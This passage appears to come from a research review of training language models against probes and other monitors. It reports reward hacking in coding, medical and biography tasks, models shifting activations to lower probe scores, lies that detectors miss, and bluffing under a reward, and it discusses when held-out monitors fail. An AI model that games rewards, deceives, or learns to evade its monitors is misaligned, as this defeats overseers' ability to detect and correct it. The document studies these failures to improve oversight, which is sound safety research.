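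One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results. If training exploited a mistake that Gemini makes consistently, the evaluation would count the result as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked many verdicts by hand, which reduces this risk. They argue that in this case the model could learn the desired behaviour more easily than it could evade the probe, but that further optimization might change this. The approach is tempting because it saves so much money. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini do it with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

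A probe run on a frozen copy of the model can still miss lies when the wording changes. Cundy and Gleave also ran their probe on an unchanged model, and training still produced lies that the probe missed.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

All these probes made mistakes before training began. Whether the mistakes matter depends on whether training can learn where they are, and Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured this directly. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted. They built three environments for Qwen3-4B in which it arises without any prompting:

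- In a coding task, a flaw in the testing procedure lets wrong programs pass.
- In a medical chat, the model gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- In a biography task, detail counts double, so a model can gain by inventing facts.

They ran every experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. In the coding task, they compared simulated monitors with two real ones: a probe fitted on other kinds of deception and a much larger language model that judged the text. They simulated monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so these monitors' mistakes had no pattern that the model could learn in training.

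A flag cost the model 3 points. A program earned 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests. A hack always passes, so if a simulated monitor has accuracy a, a hack earns 3.5 − 3a on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns

0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a)

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. The two are equal when

a = 1 − p/2

Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking first spread, so they earn more reward on average than hacking if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate. The table shows the same calculation for the real monitors, using their error rates before training.

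| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Non-hacks flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Language-model judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and improving the model's programming. The comparison measures the difference between passive error, which stays the same whatever the system does, and exploitable error, which the system can learn to produce.

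The 90% monitor has an advantage partly because it catches more hacks. Comparing the 70% monitor with the judge is more informative, because they catch nearly the same share of hacks at the start. The simulated monitor raises about nine times as many false alarms, which should make it clearly worse, but it kept catching 70% of whatever hacks the model tried, while the judge's detection rate fell during training. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy on hacks dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in training dropped by 30% to 34%, so training a model against one monitor can also make its hacks harder for other monitors to detect.

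The real monitors therefore failed to prevent hacking in most runs. With the probe, the model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the score. Fel and colleagues had warned that this could happen under indirect pressure.

Weak or rare penalties did not stop hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed it but tended to shift the activations more. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs at the strongest setting collapsed into useless answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them prevented the shift but not the hacking. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs trained this way ended in hacking, because similar behaviour just outside the definition of a hack was still rewarded.

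Wong and colleagues then used a more sensitive threshold and easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or dropped flagged answers. In the medical chat, these changes together lowered the hacking rate by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. That probe caught 68% of hallucinations in test data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, and better monitors might have worked for longer.

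### Was an honest strategy within reach?

The five studies differ in their models, probes and training methods, so no single factor can explain their results. But it is useful to compare how much reward the model could get by behaving well and how much more it could get otherwise.

| Setting | Honest strategy | Extra reward for bad behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, probe as the only reward | Solve the problem, possible less than 60% of the time | A high score on unsolved problems too | Accuracy fell |
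| Lie detector used in labelling | Tell the truth, always possible | 1 point if the lie passes | Honest or deceptive, depending on conditions |
| Probe in the loss | Give a harmless or honest answer | None | Only the score changed with a frozen probe, behaviour improved with refitted ones |
| Correcting false claims | Retract the claim or correct it | None intended | Modest improvement |
| Coding with a loophole | Solve the problem, often too hard | Full reward on unsolved problems | Mostly hacking with the first real monitors |

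Prasad and colleagues' model could easily earn a good score honestly, because even a model that doesn't know the right date can retract the wrong one. In Countdown and the coding task, a model that could not solve a problem had no honest way to earn the full reward, so exploiting the probe or the loophole offered a much larger gain in reward. Cundy and Gleave's model could always tell the truth because it was given the facts, but an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth.

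The best evidence that this matters comes from Wong and colleagues, because they varied the difficulty of the problems within one environment. The model initially solved 20% of the hard problems, 38% of the medium ones and 49% of the easy ones. By the formula above, a monitor with random errors would need to be at least 90%, 81% and 76% accurate, respectively, for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacking. Without a monitor, hacking took over in all runs on the hard set and 60% of runs on the easy set. Hacking was also less frequent on easier problems when a probe or judge was used. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay hacking.

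However, a model may not change its behaviour even when an honest strategy is available. The models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gained nothing from harmful answers, but those trained against a frozen probe remained harmful, apparently because changing their activations was an easier way to lower the loss.

The length of training also complicates the comparison. In the Stanford run that began with the trained model, the probe's score had risen by 0.11 after 20 steps and accuracy had not fallen, so the training would have looked harmless if it had stopped there. The runs with refitted probes lasted 30 to 50 steps, which may have been too short to show the effects of longer training.

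Training against a probe can also make the probe less accurate when the model behaves well. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of the model's answers at the start, and every flag was a false alarm. The model never started hacking, so it could reduce the penalty only by lowering the probe's scores on its honest answers. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing. When the researchers tested it on known hacks, using the trained model's activations, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

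## When a probe stops working, is the information gone?

A probe can lose accuracy because the network no longer represents a property, or because the network now represents it elsewhere or in another form. Fel and colleagues separate these possibilities with five levels of monitoring. The first is the original probe, and each later level lets one more thing change: the probe's direction, its type, its layer, and finally the model that does the reading.

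| Level | Monitor | What its failure shows | What its failure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | This probe no longer separates bad cases from good ones | That the information or the behaviour is gone |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | No single direction at this layer separates the labelled cases well | That the layer has lost the information |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer probably lacks the information in any form that such a probe can learn | That other layers have lost it |
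| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The information is missing or unreadable there too | That the rest of the network has lost it |
| 5 | Another model that reads the input or output | The text gives this model no sign of the property | Anything about the trained model's activations |

A failure further down the table rules out more, but a success there shows less. A nonlinear probe can do part of the computation itself, so it may succeed at a layer where the network has not computed the property. Even a linear probe can do this to some extent. Méloux and colleagues, for example, used one to predict the sentiment of film reviews from a network with random weights. A success at the fifth level shows only that the behaviour can be detected from the text.

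The levels leave out the choice of which token the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined what language models represent about a text's authorship before and after post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It found that the old probes still worked on the tokens of the text itself but did less well where the model forms its answer. New probes at that position also did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts. A developer who refitted a probe only at the answer would have seen an apparent loss of information, even though the information was still intact a few tokens earlier.

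### Three things that can happen to a concept

Fel and colleagues' clearest examples come from image recognition. They trained a network to tell land birds from water birds on photographs in which every land bird appeared over land and every water bird over water. The background predicted the label perfectly, so the network could classify the photographs without using the bird. They then tried several ways to stop it from using the background, and the original background probe failed for three different reasons.

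In runs where the penalty always acted on the same direction, the network came to represent the background along a new direction, where a refitted linear probe can still detect it.

In other runs, the layer no longer contained the information. Under one type of penalty, photographs of the same kind of bird over land and over water produced nearly the same activations, and a new nonlinear probe failed along with the original.

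The information could also remain only in nonlinear form. After a standard method for hiding a concept from linear probes was applied at a middle layer, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59. Nonlinear probes still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Later layers compute only from earlier ones, so the information must have been present throughout. The two kinds of photograph had the same average activations at that layer but differed in how the activations spread around the average, which a linear probe cannot use.

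Information comes back depending on whether using it still improves performance on the task. Fel and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, a new encoding begins to grow as soon as the old one is blocked, at an initial speed proportional to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining errors. If the model does just as well without the concept, that correlation is zero and nothing grows. They don't claim that the three outcomes are the only ones. For example, a concept might spread over several layers or tokens.

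### Direct and indirect pressure on the same probe

The gradient formula from the first section predicts that direct pressure should damage a probe most. Its log π term changes how often the model gives each answer, while its ∇s term, present only under direct pressure, changes the score that a given answer receives. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, with a penalty of 3, and otherwise a harmless answer with no penalty. The average penalty is 1.8. Training can lower it to 0.3 either by cutting the harmful answer's frequency to 10% or by reducing that answer's penalty to 0.5. In the second case, the model still gives the harmful answer 60% of the time.

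We cannot tell these two cases apart from the average penalty, but we can by scoring a fixed set of texts, because only direct pressure acts on the score of a fixed text.

Fel and colleagues ran this test in the harmfulness setting of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, with the same Mistral and Llama models. They passed 1,000 existing harmful and safe answers through each trained model and applied the original probe. In models trained with no penalty for harm, the probe's AUROC was 0.87. When gradients passed through the probe's score, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the original probe served only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

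The researchers trained each version once, with one seed, so small differences between versions mean little. The large drop is more convincing because it occurred in both models and because a further comparison isolates its cause. In that comparison, the basic loss was computed using a frozen copy of the model, so it depended only on the text. Adding a probe loss on the trained model's own activations lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

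The original probe failed under direct pressure whether or not the researchers kept refitting the probe used in training. But as in the earlier study, only refitting made the models much less harmful. Their harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to between 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.53 to 0.62 for models trained with a fixed probe. The models trained with refitting also left about half or more of a set of safe but alarming-sounding questions unanswered. No one could have told from the original probe's accuracy alone which models had become less harmful.

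In a second test, run with three seeds, Qwen3.5-9B played the arithmetic game Countdown as an agent and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. A probe read its activations as it chose its next action. Under direct pressure, the original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good cases and on bad ones, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 over 150 updates. Guessing would give 0.5. When the probe's score served only as a reward, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.87 and 0.90. New linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all cases.

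All these versions of the model almost stopped opening the file, so the probe's loss of accuracy was not evasion in the sense used here. The loss would still matter to anyone relying on the old probe to detect a return of the cheating. It also matters for the indirect version, where a fall in accuracy from 0.98 to 0.87 or 0.90 raised the error rate from 2% to between 10% and 13%.

### What longer training did to the harmfulness probes

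After 400 updates of direct pressure on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The probe was still informative, because anyone who knew it had reversed could invert its scores and get an AUROC of 0.70. But a developer who kept trusting its flags would do worse than guessing.

New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes did only 0.02 to 0.04 better, and they had a similar advantage in a model trained without any penalty for harm. The model therefore represented harmfulness in different directions, with little sign of a shift to nonlinear form. The training probe read activations at layer 19, but old probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because gradients from layer 19 pass back through all earlier layers. A developer who moves to another layer may therefore need a new probe there too.

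A probe can keep working even when the difference it detects changes direction. Fel and colleagues tracked the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe answers. In one Mistral run, where the reward came from a frozen copy, this difference turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. Suppose the difference starts at (1, 0) and the probe's weight vector is w = (1, 0). If training changes the difference to (1, 1.2), it has turned by about 50 degrees, but the probe's average scores for the two groups still differ by 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning models trained on the outputs of other models.

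A working probe doesn't prove that a model behaves well, either. When the rewards came from a frozen copy, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates of Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 updates of Llama. By then, the training pressure was acting on the models' text instead of their activations. The models answered harmful requests with long moralizing speeches or strings of refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe but alarming-sounding questions, and Llama answered 58%.

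### Probes that degrade with no probe in training

Training of any kind can make a probe less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two language models and then updated the models in ordinary ways, without using the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely affected the probes. But after light fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of them lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and about one in seven fell below 0.70.

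AUROC understates the practical damage. Over all updates, probes that detect harmful prompts lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

In Duan's experiments, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Refitting does not always recover this much. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied whether probes can read which items in a prompt belong together. During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at the end reached 0.792, recovering only about half of the loss.

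Training with a text classifier can even harm probe performance more than training with a probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the small model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one, as judged by a text classifier, one probe or ten probes. Before training, 23% of its replies were toxic. The last two columns of the table give AUROC after training, for probes not used in training and for newly fitted ones.

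| Judge of toxicity | Toxic replies after training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe's scores favors keeping the features that the probe reads. This is possible, but the experiment used one seed, and new linear probes did much worse than the old ones after the model was trained against the classifier. That is odd, because a new linear probe could in principle copy an old one, so with enough data it should not do much worse. The new probes may partly have lacked toxic examples. If they were trained on 500 replies, as the original ones were, only about 55 would have been toxic. The classifier also supplied the test labels, and the replies it still labeled toxic after the model was trained against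 it may have been mostly borderline cases, which are hard for any probe.

The order of the results also changed with the training method. When the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with gradients passing through a probe's score, held-out probes ended at about 0.945, slightly below the 0.957 they reached without a probe in training. When Fel and colleagues trained their models on the verdicts of a text-based judge of harmfulness, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87, so training on a text classifier does not always do this damage. Still, a model trained on a probe should be compared with one that reached similar behaviour by other means. Comparing it with an untrained model would make the probe look responsible for changes that any training might cause.

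### A direction that survives and a threshold that does not

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles in which it had to say whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. The answer "derivable" received some reward even without a proof, and in some runs the model learned to give it almost every time, whether or not it was correct. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to distinguish statements that follow from statements that don't, and they never used the probe in training.

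In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still separated derivable from underivable statements with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original threshold, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable statements as derivable, just as the models now did. The scores of underivable statements had moved past the threshold but were still generally lower than those of derivable ones. In runs that ended with an honest model, the probe was still correct 91% to 99.6% of the time with the old threshold.

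The probe needed only a new threshold, not a new direction. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have found nothing wrong. Anyone using the probe to catch false claims of derivability would have missed more than half of them in each of the ten models.

No process selected against this probe, but the reward favoured the answer "derivable", and the scores moved the same way. A probe may be at particular risk when training rewards the behaviour it is meant to detect.

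### Why did rewards alone shift the activations in one study?

Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. Wong and colleagues found that penalties in the reward were enough to shift the activations and lower the score. The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Harmful answers, Fel and colleagues | Forbidden file, Fel and colleagues | Coding loophole, Wong and colleagues |
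|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 50 | 150 | 400 |
| Seeds | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Task reward for the bad behaviour | None | Full | Full |
| Honest alternative | Always available | Learned almost perfectly | Worked about 35% of the time when hacking spread |
| Probe | Linear | Linear | Nonlinear, fitted on other tasks |
| Texts used to check the probe | Existing answers | The original model's attempts | The trained model's own answers |
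| Measure | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Change in the probe's score |
| Result with rewards only | 0.87 to 0.84–0.86 | 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 | Score 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Part of the conflict may come from the use of different measures. Suppose a probe scores bad cases at 0.8 and good cases at 0.4, and flags anything above 0.7. If every score falls by 0.24, the probe still ranks all bad cases above all good ones and its AUROC is still 1.0, but it no longer flags anything. Scores can therefore shift a lot while AUROC barely changes, much as they did in the logic puzzles.

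The choice of texts could also hide a change. Fel and colleagues tested their probes on texts the trained models had not written. If training shifts the activations mainly for the kind of answer the model now gives, a test on older texts will miss some of the shift.

How long the bad behaviour lasted probably matters too. In the coding runs, the model first found hacks that the probe already scored too low, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The training method compares several answers to the same problem. Once most of them are hacks that pass the tests, they differ mainly in whether the probe flags them, so the probe has a large influence on what the model learns. In the forbidden-file experiment, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten updates. The penalty there also shrank as the answers to a problem received more similar rewards, and vanished when the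 rewards were equal, whereas a flag in the coding task always deducted 3 points.

But this explanation is incomplete. Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe to hacks from three earlier coding runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, they found no hacking and no shift. In seven runs that saw the training data in other orders, the probe again suppressed hacking, but its score still fell by 0.32. So the activations can shift under indirect pressure even if the bad behaviour never takes hold. Blocking the gradient removes the most direct route to a lower score, but Fel and colleagues' own result of 0.87 to 0.90 for the forbidden file suggests other routes remain. Nobody has yet applied both sets of measurements to the same long runs.

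### Refitting needs trustworthy examples

In nearly all these experiments, a new linear probe could still detect the property. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes mostly from properties that people can label by looking at the text or the actions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted its harmfulness probes throughout training on the same 1,500 labelled answers, half of them harmful. Harmful answers such as instructions for a bomb are easy to recognize, but a lie about what the model believes, or help that is deliberately worse than it could be, may be hard to label because it can look the same as an honest answer.

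Suppose that a model deceives its users in 100 of 1,000 answers, and that reviewers recognize 60 of these and label the other 40 honest. A new probe fitted on the labels may learn to flag the 60 and pass the 40. By the reviewers' labels it then catches every case of deception, while the true figure is 60%. More labels from the same reviewers won't reveal the problem. If training has also favoured deception that reviewers miss, the 40 may become 80 without any change in the probe's apparent accuracy. (Whether repeated refitting settles down is a separate matter, and a stable probe could have exactly this flaw.)

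Developers can do without the reviewers by running the current model on old texts whose labels they trust, as Fel and colleagues did. But they can't tell from such texts whether the probe would catch deception that the model itself produces.

Another option is to instruct a model to lie, so that the label is certain. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* took its examples of dishonesty from a dataset of instructed lies. But these may differ from lies told for other reasons. In their review of earlier work, Bottman and Oblomkov describe a study of a model that had learned to hack coding tasks. A new probe trained on examples from those tasks still separated hacks from honest code, while new probes for deception in general did much worse. The best training examples are therefore instances of the behaviour the probe is meant to detect, which are also the hardest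 to get if that behaviour is hidden.

Some repairs need no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, fitted a map that turns the new activations back into the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 degraded probes Duan tried it on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes activations by their relation to a set of reference points, which makes the probe less sensitive to such changes. After fine-tuning on refusals, ordinary probes on one model lost up to 8.1 points, while the best probes of this kind lost 1.2 points or less on average.

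These methods work well for drift, but neither study trained a model on its monitor's score. A map fitted on everyday texts captures how the activations of those texts have moved. If training has moved the bad cases differently, and the unlabelled texts contain few of them, the map could fit almost perfectly and still misplace the bad cases. To check for this, the developer again needs bad cases with trustworthy labels.

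## Should internal readings be used in training, and what should be kept back for testing?

Bad cases with trustworthy labels are scarce, so developers have good reason to value a monitor that has never been used in training. Training on a monitor's score may improve behaviour, but it also makes the monitor less useful as a test. Researchers have argued about this trade-off for years. The dispute intensified in early 2026, when Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, announced that it wanted to steer training with interpretability tools.

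### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to training on internal readings in the institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts, he argued, selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

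Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers have a technique T for analysing M. The rule allows them to train on X but never on M or T, because they rely on T to detect misbehaviour. It applies to the model's activations and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

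Mowshowitz calls the bits of optimization pressure that come from T precious, and a small calculation shows why. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. Suppose that any model built without regard to the monitor has at most a 0.1% chance of being bad and passing. A developer who stops at the first pass, within ten attempts, has at most ten possible final models, so the chance of releasing a bad one is at most 1%. If the developer instead adjusts the model after each of ten verdicts, regardless of the result, there are up to 2^10 = 1,024 possible final models. The same calculation then gives an upper bound that exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A gradient carries far more information than ten verdicts because it supplies a number for every weight at every step.

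Filtering can also go wrong if developers repeat it and each version builds on the last one that passed. Suppose they train a model in 50 stages. Each attempt at a stage has a 9% chance of introducing a fault that the monitor always detects and a 1% chance of introducing one that it never detects. After a flag, the developers return to the previous version and repeat the stage. The chance that a completed stage has added a hidden fault is then

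0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 1.1%

and the chance that the final model has at least one is 42%. Without the monitor, the model would almost certainly (99.5%) have some fault, so the monitor has done a lot of good. But every fault that remains is one it cannot see, and its clean reading of the final model gives no information about them.

The weakness of using internal readings only for testing is that a test doesn't show developers how to build a model that passes honestly. Yudkowsky himself says, in the item just before the one on detectors, that knowing a moderately powerful system is planning to kill people doesn't enable anyone to build a more powerful one that isn't.

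### All training optimizes a proxy

Neel Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored Wong and colleagues' study of reward hacking. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he defends research on using internal readings in training. He claims only that nobody yet knows whether companies should train their leading models this way.

All training optimizes some proxy for what developers want, including the scores that human raters and language-model judges give to outputs. By convention, training on outputs is acceptable, training on the chain of thought is bad, and few people train on activations. Nanda sees no principled reason for these distinctions. Activations might even be a better proxy for some purposes. A model that behaves well for good reasons can produce the same output as one that behaves well only because it is being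 watched, so scoring the output can't favour the first.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a review of the arguments, adds that today's models are helpful and honest in most contexts, and that training on imperfect proxies helped make them so. The charge of inconsistency does not apply to one critic it describes, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, because he also objects to training on ratings of outputs. He argues that such training rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves behind the problems that are hardest to notice. But anyone who adopts his position has to give up most of the methods companies now use to make models behave.

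Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, defended the conventional view on different grounds. He argued that a developer who has trained on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who has also trained on the chain of thought can still check the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has nothing further upstream to check. If the bad behaviour then seems to disappear, the obvious possibility is that it remains but can no longer be detected in the activations.

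Nanda answered that "model internals" covers many tools, which need not all fail together. If linear probes break, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The experiments described earlier partly support this reply, since new probes usually worked where old ones had failed. But they also show that probes can fail together, because when Fel and colleagues trained against a probe at one layer, the old probes at most other layers lost accuracy too.

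Schoen and Nanda also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to adopt any method that seems to cure reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it only hides the problem, and thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Nanda thinks it would be easy to show that a method hides the problem, but that critics would also have to show that the monitoring tool that training broke had been worth keeping. That was easy to show for chains of thought, because anyone can read them. For activations, Nanda thought in February 2026 that the only clear success was probes for detecting misuse.

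Nanda worries about refitting the probe during training. Developers who train against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterwards, but refitting the probe every 100 steps or so pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. However, Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that it did. New linear probes still worked after the paper's refitted runs, but those runs lasted 50 steps at most, so they hardly test Nanda's worry.

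Nanda saw little immediate danger, because the training systems of leading companies would be very awkward to change. When a reader questioned this, Nanda conceded that adding a probe's score to the reward would be only fairly annoying, but still expected regular refitting to be very annoying. One commenter replied that the work would take a few days at most. Nanda also noted that many reward models already amount to a linear probe on a network's last layer. The comparison is good, but a reward model normally reads its own activations rather than those of the model being trained, so it is closer to Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy than to a probe on the model itself.

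### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, wants to use interpretability for more than scoring answers. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), he proposes examining what a model would learn from each training example and letting developers keep only part of what it would learn.

His illustration is a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can label. Let fᵢ be the direction of feature i, aᵢ(t) its strength at token t, and g(t) the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. The effect of the text on feature i is then roughly

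the average over t of aᵢ(t) × (fᵢ · g(t))

In the example, arithmetic and pirate features have large values, and so do less expected ones, such as those for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the loss still favours pirate speech and the model finds another way to produce it. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop", and he reports that some of Goodfire's methods have held up in its experiments so far. Nanda explains when an intervention might hold up. If a model can do well on the task only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. But if there is another solution that developers would be happy with, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn.

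A sceptic can reply that the method controls only what the autoencoder represents and people have labelled correctly, so whatever the loss still favours can move into the rest. The published evidence is also limited. In Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations, training accounted for only a modest part of the improvement. That work also dealt with false claims, which are easier to label than bad motives. McGrath himself calls the possible ways of keeping a valid test hypothetical, and says they would need extensive testing before being used near a leading company's training run.

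The tools are nevertheless reaching customers. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at Aether, reports that in July Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing the method of using probes as rewards.

### Must the loop close?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls the straightforward version of such training almost certainly a very bad idea. But he thinks the human brain does something similar and at least partly avoids the problems.

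His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see. So the brain's reward system must respond to something in the brain's model of the world, much as a probe responds to activations. Why don't people learn to represent their friends' suffering in a form that the reward system can't detect?

Byrnes's answer is that the brain stores and updates beliefs separately from desires. In his simplified picture, a plan is a pattern of activity b on the belief side, and desires are a set of weights v that give it a score,

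score = v·b

The monitor reads b and affects the reward, but the reward changes only v. Prediction errors change the system that produces b. If someone believes a friend is well when she is not, the belief leads to wrong predictions, and learning corrects it. Byrnes writes that "the loop doesn't close" because no gradient from the reward pushes b away from what the monitor detects.

He added a correction, dated February 13, 2026, because this was too simple. Suppose the belief side already contains two deceptive plans, A, which sets off the monitor, and B, which does not. Deception has a task reward of 3, honesty has a reward of 2, and a flag carries a penalty of 5. Plan A then earns −2, honesty earns 2, and plan B earns 3. A system that has never tried B settles on honesty, but if it happens to try B once, the reward makes B more likely next time. Some plans partway to B may also earn slightly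 more than honesty, in which case the system can reach B step by step.

In Fel and colleagues' formula, separating beliefs from desires removes the ∇s term and leaves the log π term. Using a frozen copy of a language model does the same. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read an unchanged model, yet training still produced lies that the detector missed. Byrnes thinks the separation still helps, because the reward cannot directly create plan B if nothing like it already exists.

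It is unclear how to build the separation into a language model, because the same weights seem to hold both what it predicts and what it tends to do. One reader suggested gradient routing, which confines chosen updates to chosen weights, so that rewards based on a monitor would change only the weights responsible for desires. The same reader warned that such weights may not exist, and that forcing a model to have them might make it less capable. Human compassion isn't wholly reassuring either. Byrnes notes that it fails in many everyday situations, and people can keep b from containing what would hurt by, for example, not reading the news from a war zone.

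### What developers should keep back

Many people on both sides agree that, whatever developers train on, they should keep some monitors out of training, and that these should make different mistakes from the monitors used in training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* treats this condition as the one developers must not break. Schoen's objection is based on the lack of a held-out detector, and McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Mowshowitz's rule is the strictest version, which keeps for testing every tool that reads the model's reasoning or activations.

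A monitor is more useful as a filter than as a training target, for the reasons given in the first section. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an example from the researcher Matt MacDermott in which a model that passes a test has a 50% chance of being aligned if developers use the test only as a filter. The chance is 10% if they train against the test and it is easy to circumvent.

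A second monitor protects developers only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, for two monitors with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

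m² + ρ m(1 − m)

The share of one monitor's misses that a held-out monitor would also miss matters more when the first monitor is used in training. If training removes every bad case the first monitor can detect and leaves the rest unchanged, the only bad cases left for the held-out monitor to find are those the first one misses.

| Correlation between misses | Bad cases that both miss | Share of the training monitor's misses that the held-out monitor also misses |
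|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

With a modest correlation of 0.3, a held-out monitor that missed a tenth of bad cases before training would miss more than a third of those that remain afterward. Developers who knew only the original miss rate would have no reason to suspect this.

Adding more monitors of the same type doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that 5% of bad cases are invisible to every monitor of a certain type, and that each such monitor independently misses a further 5% of all bad cases. Two together miss about 5.3%, and twenty still miss 5%. Developers need a different type of monitor that can detect those cases.

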